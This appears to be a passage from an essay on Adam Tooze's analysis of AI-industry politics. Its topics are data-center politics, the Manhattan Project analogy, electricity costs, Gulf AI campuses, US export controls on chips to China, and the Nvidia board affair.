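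The companies' behavior around the election fits Tooze's idea of an alliance of convenience fairly well, and their next such alliance may be with the Democrats. Gold (2026) reports in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that even before the vote, industry leaders welcomed at the White House were bracing for a Democratic Congress. Two days after the election, OpenAI proposed renaming data centers "compute campuses" and offered money for school lunches, parks and emergency services. Curi expects construction to slow but not stop. Virginia, which Democrats run, is the country's largest data-center hub, and unions are among the strongest supporters of building more. Tooze warned that the Democrats were "deeply implicated" in Trump's economy.

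### Why AI is not a Manhattan Project

Tooze returned to the question of control in October 2026, in a *Financial Times* column about the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. US officials have also compared AI development to that program. In 2024 a congressional commission on China called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and the energy secretary, Chris Wright, later called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). The White House has linked the original project to its Genesis Mission, which connects computing and data at the national laboratories for AI-assisted research.

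Tooze objects that the bomb was a state project. He cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Much of it went to private contractors, who worked hard to keep Washington alarmed, but officials set the goal and supplied the money. The program also began an era of government-funded research at big universities, which Trump's administration and Musk now oppose.

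AI came out of the technology and business of search engines and advertising, after private companies had overtaken the government as funders of research. Those companies have turned from their own cash to outside investors, which ties Wall Street to a technology that some of its makers call an existential risk. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn of such risks and ask for regulation, people suspect them of trying to protect a fragile monopoly, a commercial motive that nobody had to suspect in the physicists at Los Alamos.

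Consumer prices have roughly doubled since the mid-1990s, so the Brookings figure for the nuclear program comes to about $11 trillion in today's dollars, spread over 57 years. That is close to the $10.3 trillion Van Nieuwerburgh forecasts for AI over eight years. The American economy was much smaller during the Cold War, so each dollar spent on the nuclear program was a heavier burden, but the government never needed that spending to turn a profit.

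In the newsletter that accompanied the column, Tooze passed on a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a huge stock market crash. Stopping AI might cause one, and fear of a crash gives governments a reason to keep going even if they come to think the technology dangerous. This point is the most useful part of his case because the nuclear comparison hides that pressure, but it is easy to overstate. In November voters restricted data centers by large majorities despite the risk to share prices, and Tooze observed that most Americans do not follow the stock market closely. Slowing construction in some states is, however, much less drastic than halting AI.

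Tooze concedes that the contrast is not absolute. Private firms took part in the Manhattan Project, and state money and technology helped build Silicon Valley. The Pentagon also sometimes steps in when it fears that a powerful new model threatens national security. His point about money still holds, because the wartime contractors were filling government orders, while today's companies are spending their own and their investors' funds. The exceptions are stronger evidence against any claim that the state has lost control, because a government that can shut a developer out of defense work has real power over the industry, even if it uses that power erratically.

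The congressional commission could also accept everything Tooze says about the origins of AI. It was recommending a state program, and the lack of one is hardly an argument against creating it. Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison is misdirecting policy, but she finds something else in it worth keeping. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide to release a model that other people may use to do great harm. Tooze's emphasis on finance draws attention away from that personal power, which is odd given his interest in hyper-agency.

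Tooze himself had found the comparison with the atomic bomb useful when he spoke to students in Beijing. He first tried to explain AI through Marx, as human creativity turned into an alien force that crushes its makers. The students stared at him blankly, so he switched to the bomb and the film *Oppenheimer*. His July account of the talk then contrasts the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who chose to work through the state, with Musk, who wants to replace that world. That account already contained the argument he made in October, so he had not reversed himself. But the Beijing talk shows that the bomb can help explain the danger of AI even if it is a poor guide to who owns AI.

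### Electricity

In 2025 Tooze thought electricity might be the most important practical source of tension between Trump and the hyperscalers. He saw no business sense in Trump's hostility to renewable energy, but he expected it to raise costs only "at the margin" and advised readers not to bet on a lack of windmills stopping the companies.

Demand is growing fast enough to test that advice. The International Energy Agency (2026), in its *World Energy Outlook*, projects that the world's data centers will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly double the 485 they used in 2025. AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the increase. The increase averages about 59 gigawatts over a year, nearly as much as the capacity at stake in Texas alone, which is another reason to doubt that developers will build everything they have proposed there. The agency also points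 to delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment, which more spending cannot quickly fix.

Tooze was right that the companies can afford more expensive electricity. Holmes cites an estimate that by 2028 a typical household near data centers will pay $70 a month more for electricity, or about 8 cents more per kilowatt-hour for a home that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month. At the same increase, a one-gigawatt campus running constantly would pay nearly $700 million a year more, which is less than 2 percent of what it cost to build. But many of its neighbors cannot easily pay another $840 a year, and because they vote, a cost that was marginal to the hyperscalers became a serious political obstacle. Tooze had not considered that household bills could have this effect.

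### The Gulf

Tooze credited Trump with being usefully flexible in one respect. He wrote that Joe Biden's administration had divided the world along ideological lines, while Trump had "opened the door in the Gulf", where there was "plenty of energy". Washington went further in July 2026, making Nvidia's AI chips easier to export to the United Arab Emirates, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026). *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (AGSI, 2026) reports that Silicon Valley began exploring whether to move some of its computing abroad as opposition grew at home, and that Saudi Arabia and the Emirates are competing for the business.

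The Emirates have plentiful oil and gas, but not necessarily spare electricity. At full capacity, their planned AI campus could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The country would have to add power plants and transmission lines on a matching scale, in a region close to the war with Iran. Tooze's view of the Emirates had become more negative by July 2026, when he listed them with Russia and Israel among the "war-mongering" middle powers.

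Trump may also reverse his own opening to the Gulf. In November he threatened to raise taxes on companies that build abroad, adding to the risks facing a $153 billion pipeline of Gulf projects, according to MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026).

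## The contest with China over chips

The chips that Trump agreed to send to the Gulf fall under export controls that Washington wrote mainly with China in mind. In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring a license, which it would normally refuse, to sell China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment for making them. *DeepSeek Reflects Both the Success and Failure of US Tech Containment*, an essay in *The Diplomat*, also lists software and skilled people among the things that successive rounds of controls have restricted. The rules apply to foreign companies too, because almost every advanced chip factory uses American machines or software.

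Washington may intend the controls to keep advanced technology from the Chinese military, or to hold back China's technological development as a whole. Tooze has argued since 2023 that nobody can do the first without doing the second.

### Biden's terms

Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen gave the official defense in April 2023, saying that the United States had no reason to stifle China's modernization and would aim its security measures at narrow targets. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called this approach a small yard with a high fence, meaning strict protection for a few technologies and ordinary trade in the rest.

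Tooze replied within days in a Foreign Policy column, *America Has Dictated Its Economic Peace Terms to China*. He wrote that Yellen's promise could hold only if the technology that matters for security were incidental to modernization in general, which he called a "Goldilocks" vision. The measures she described as targeted already covered Huawei, then the world leader in 5G networks, along with the entire chip supply chain and most of China's major research universities. Chips have since become even harder to treat as incidental. Tooze (2026) noted in *Top Links 1290 Chips overtake oil and gas* that world trade in chips now exceeds trade in oil and gas.

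A defender could reply that Washington cannot tell what a chip is used for once it reaches a Chinese data center, so even a purely military aim requires a ban on civilian buyers. A defender who argues this explains why the rules are so broad but concedes Tooze's point about their effect. Some officials also described an aim wider than a narrow military restriction. In *Has DeepSeek popped the AI bubble?*, Gave quotes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo talking in 2021 about how to "slow down China's rate of innovation". The essay in *The Diplomat* quotes the goal of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in AI.

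Yellen said conflict was avoidable because the American economy was strong and China was not about to overtake it. Tooze also asked what would follow if that changed. He thought Beijing could never accept a status quo in which Washington decides which Chinese growth is harmless, and that China, unlike Japan and Germany after 1945, must aim at least for parity. He therefore wanted the United States to negotiate peaceful change, but he did not say what it should offer, which is the hardest part of his proposal.

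The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the domestic half of the policy, set aside $39 billion to subsidize chip factories in the United States and restricted recipients from expanding advanced production in China for ten years. Tooze found it perplexing that Yellen denied any hostility to Chinese growth while celebrating laws with "strong anti-Chinese elements". Three days after his column, Sullivan explained the reasoning behind the policy in a speech on a "new Washington consensus". According to American Affairs, he argued that the old order had trusted markets too much, and that America had lost factories and been left with fragile supply chains as a result. He also argued that free trade had failed to make China more liberal.

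Tooze doubted the industrial side of this program. In the title of a 2024 essay, he called Intel "the weak link in the chip strategy of Bidenomics". According to Personal Learnings' *Chartbook*, an online collection of summaries, the essay contrasts slow public subsidies with the huge sums that chip factories need, which had led Intel to seek money from private equity. The $39 billion in public subsidies is also small compared with the AI boom, whose five largest spenders spend that much in less than three weeks at their 2026 rate of more than $800 billion a year.

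*Chartbook 225 Not de-escalation, or economic peace, but managed tension* (Tooze, 2023) described Yellen's visit to Beijing that July as part of an open-ended sparring match rather than a thaw. Tooze argued that neither side wanted a knockout but each hit hard enough to force a reaction. His earlier column had warned that Washington was asking for a fight. The later description has held up better, since both governments have kept adding restrictions and bargaining over them.

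### Whether denial preserves a lead

The controls rest on the premise that a country without the best chips will stay behind. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model, and a week later its iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025). Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might even be speeding up China's progress, because the shortage of chips was leading Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently. When Tooze raised the prospect of a cheap Chinese rival that September, he was thinking of its effect on American investors.

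DeepSeek is a poor test of the premise, however. Heim and Huang point out in *DeepSeek what the headlines miss* that real restrictions on AI chips began only in October 2023. The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded two limits, one on calculation speed and one on the speed of data exchange with other chips. To stay under the second limit, Nvidia sold China the H800, which exchanged data more slowly than the banned H100 but calculated just as fast. The Wire China reports that the Commerce Department recognized its mistake within a month but took a year to fix it.

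The H100 has 6.7 times the computational performance of the H20, the next chip Nvidia designed for China. A company would need about 13,400 H20s to do the same calculations as 2,000 H800s. The Wire China also reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made at least hundreds of thousands of restricted AI chip dies for Huawei before Washington tightened its rules for chip factories in January 2025. DeepSeek's success is therefore stronger evidence of slow enforcement than of a failed ban, though its engineers will keep whatever they learned about efficiency.

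The best sign that export controls still slow China is the gap in computing power. A 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs puts American companies' share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 70 percent and Chinese companies' at around 10. A training run that needed 1 percent of the world total would take a tenth of the Chinese companies' capacity but only a seventieth of the American companies'. A Chinese lab can still build an excellent model by concentrating its chips, but that leaves fewer for experiments and serving customers. This shortage matters for President Xi Jinping's plan to make China the world's top AI provider, which CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models, It’s About Compute* likens to the Belt and Road, China's program of investment abroad. Export controls cannot explain the whole gap, because American companies have also spent far more.

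Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, thinks the controls help China build its own chip industry in the long run, because they push Chinese companies toward local suppliers and so create the rival Washington fears. But he also describes a government that wants its own chips anyway. Beijing launched a $47 billion chip fund in 2024 and has steered companies away from Nvidia even when they could buy from it. Its industrial plan "Made in China 2025" dates from 2015, well before the controls. If Beijing would pursue self-reliance regardless, the controls probably hasten it by less than Mueller suggests, and selling more chips would not stop it. According to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026), some American policymakers felt misled by the argument that sales would hold back China's domestic industry.

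China can also cut off supplies to the United States. In July 2023 it announced limits on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use, which Tooze counted among the blows and counterblows of managed tension. Rare earths, the metals in many powerful magnets, later gave Beijing a stronger weapon. In Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, the political scientist Henry Farrell quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio admitting that China had "cornered the market". Spectre's *"Bidenomics" in the International Context* (2024) describes this strategy with two images from the Chinese economist Yu Yongding: a "spare wheel", which is a substitute for anything a rival might cut off, and a "body lock", which keeps the rival's companies dependent on China.

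China's mineral controls take effect faster than US chip controls but are easier to overcome. A factory that runs out of magnets stops within months, while a ban on chips takes years to have its full effect. But other countries know how to mine and refine these metals and could replace China's supply in time. Copying the most advanced chipmaking machines is much harder. Mineral controls will not give China better chips, but they can harm the US enough that Washington bargains away some of its chip restrictions, a possibility that the premise of Biden's policy did not account for.

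### A state and a "zone"

In his essay for the American anniversary, Tooze saw no race between the United States and China, because he thought only China had a program. He wrote that China's program is larger than anything before it, but he recognized it as a super-sized version of what the United States and the Soviet Union did in the 20th century. He thought it would be embarrassing to claim that America still had one. He pictured the country as a Gotham City, or a "zone", instead of a single power because he thought its elites had lost their coherence.

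Tooze anticipated the reply that Thomas Jefferson wanted the United States to be a space for individuals, not a power-state. He answered that it became a power-state anyway in the 20th century and still has the Pentagon and the dollar as a result.

If Tooze is right, it is unclear what would count as an American victory. Nvidia wants to sell to China, and security officials want to stop it. Mueller adds that leading AI developers want protection from Chinese competition. An American company could win its market while the government lost control of the technology, and it would be odd to call that a victory for the United States.

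The export controls are also the best evidence against this picture. Tooze's 2023 columns describe a US government that knew what it wanted and imposed it on allies and companies, and much of that policy survived a change of president. His "zone" fits the data-center boom better than the Commerce Department's licensing office. China is also less uniform than he implies. Engelsberg Ideas' *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems* describes its technology sector as largely privately led and funded. Tooze's *Top Links 1125 AI segmentation* (2026) included a line naming Alibaba and ByteDance, both private companies, as the only major players outside the United States in every layer of the AI industry. China differs in that its government can tell such companies to stop buying from Nvidia and expect them to comply.

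Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, the historian Niall Ferguson and the Oxford researcher Lisa Klaassen defended the idea of two rivals in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026. Their essay, published in Chinese as Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), describes two "AI empires". They agree with Tooze about how each arose. China's leaders set a goal in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030 and mobilized ministries, local governments and state banks, while America's position grew out of private capital, light regulation and improvised export controls. But they think empires seldom begin with a plan, and they cite the Victorian historian John Robert Seeley's remark that Britain conquered half the world in a fit of absence of mind.

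They define an empire by others' dependence on it. A government that runs its public services on an American model can lose access overnight, whether or not anyone in Washington has a strategy. This is a good answer to Tooze about the rest of the world. It gives less support to their hope of easing the rivalry by limiting the most dangerous models, because an agreement requires someone in Washington who can make a promise and hold the companies to it.

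Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, had earlier described two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. This is closer to Tooze's view, and the two races reinforce each other. In 2021, a national commission chaired by Schmidt warned Congress about China's AI plans and asked for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the commission as full of industry insiders and credits it with a lasting influence on policy. By this account, the companies helped persuade the government that it was in a race.

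### Taiwan and Europe

Schmidt and his coauthors consider TSMC irreplaceable and think the danger of a war over Taiwan has not passed. Tooze has written about the island mainly as an exporter whose chip sales are changing world trade. In a 2024 essay on German carmakers in China, he attacked what he called "the unreality of geoeconomic realism". According to the Personal Learnings summary, he dismissed talk of a Taiwan crisis as superficial compared with the competition those carmakers were already losing. That may be right for cars, but it does not apply to AI, because a blockade of Taiwan would cut off most of the supply of advanced chips at once, whereas a carmaker loses its market over years.

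Europe matters to the export controls because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. In 2023 Tooze saw that Europeans and Americans meant different things by "de-risking". The German government wanted to spread trade and investment more widely without reducing business in China, whereas the US government wanted to cut particular links with China.

In a 2024 report, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, called for extra investment of €750 billion to €800 billion a year to make the European Union competitive. The money would cover everything from power grids to defense, and the total is close to what five American companies now spend on capex. Tooze wrote two essays on the report and titled the second "How Europe became a failed model of state-capitalist relations". By December 2025 he was asking in another title whether decline was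 really Europe's problem, or whether Europe was on "the more agreeable downleg of a K-shaped OECD". In a K-shaped OECD, a few American technology companies pull away from everyone else, including most of the United States.

### The Nvidia affair

Trump has treated the controls as something to bargain with. In 2025 his administration blocked sales of the H20 and then let them resume, which annoyed Washington's security experts (Phenomenal World, 2025). The H20 is weak at training models but valuable for running them.

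The dispute over selling chips to China reached Nvidia's board in November 2026, when the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair. *Sex, Spies and Semiconductors* (Blakeley, 2026) recounts newspaper reports that the woman had been an executive at Megaspeed, a data-center company in Singapore, and that US intelligence was tracking her on suspicion of subverting the chip controls. Huang stepped down. *Nvidia adds board oversight of national security and export compliance* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company then created a board committee on those two issues. Huang returned eleven days after he left.

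Trump said that the government had "no reason to believe" Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia posed a security risk, CBS News reports in *Trump says "no reason to believe" Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia* (2026). In *Top Links 1297 Nvidia shambles*, Tooze (2026) marveled that Trump and Vance had persuaded the board that Huang was safe, when he would have expected the board to have to persuade the government. "It was that way around!" he wrote. Rogelberg (2026) supports this reading in *Trump’s 'assurance' to Nvidia’s board over national security*, where a corporate-governance expert says that Huang's return became inevitable once the directors no longer faced legal danger.

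The assurance may still prove wrong. Trump did not disclose the information he cited, and a federal investigation of Megaspeed, scrutiny in Congress and Nvidia's own review all continue, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Defends Nvidia CEO Huang as Congress Probes Security Concerns* (2026). Scissors and Wong (2026) accuse Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China exploits in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*. Writing from the left in *Nvidia’s China Contradiction Versus the National-Security Oligarchy*, Tobita Chow (2026) sees China hawks in both parties using the scandal against a president weakened by the midterms.

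Both describe a government at odds with itself, which fits Tooze's "zone" very well. But the affair ended when one man gave his word. As in the dispute with Anthropic, Washington had real power over a company. This time Trump used that power to overrule the kind of suspicion the controls depend on.

At the start of December the controls remain in force, but their direction is unsettled. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a choice between making deals with Beijing and strictly enforcing limits on both chips and computing power, and predicts a policy somewhere in between. Much of that debate depends on the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. If it is fast, even a lead of a few months could become decisive. That is the strongest reason to keep denying China chips while its own industry catches up. Slower improvement would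 give China time to find substitutes.

Strict enforcement would also have to cover much more than shipments to China, because a Chinese company can rent chips that never leave Singapore. Mueller argues that Washington cannot control computing power without regulating more and more of the digital economy. Tooze made much the same objection to Yellen in 2023, before the controls had grown to cover other countries' data centers.
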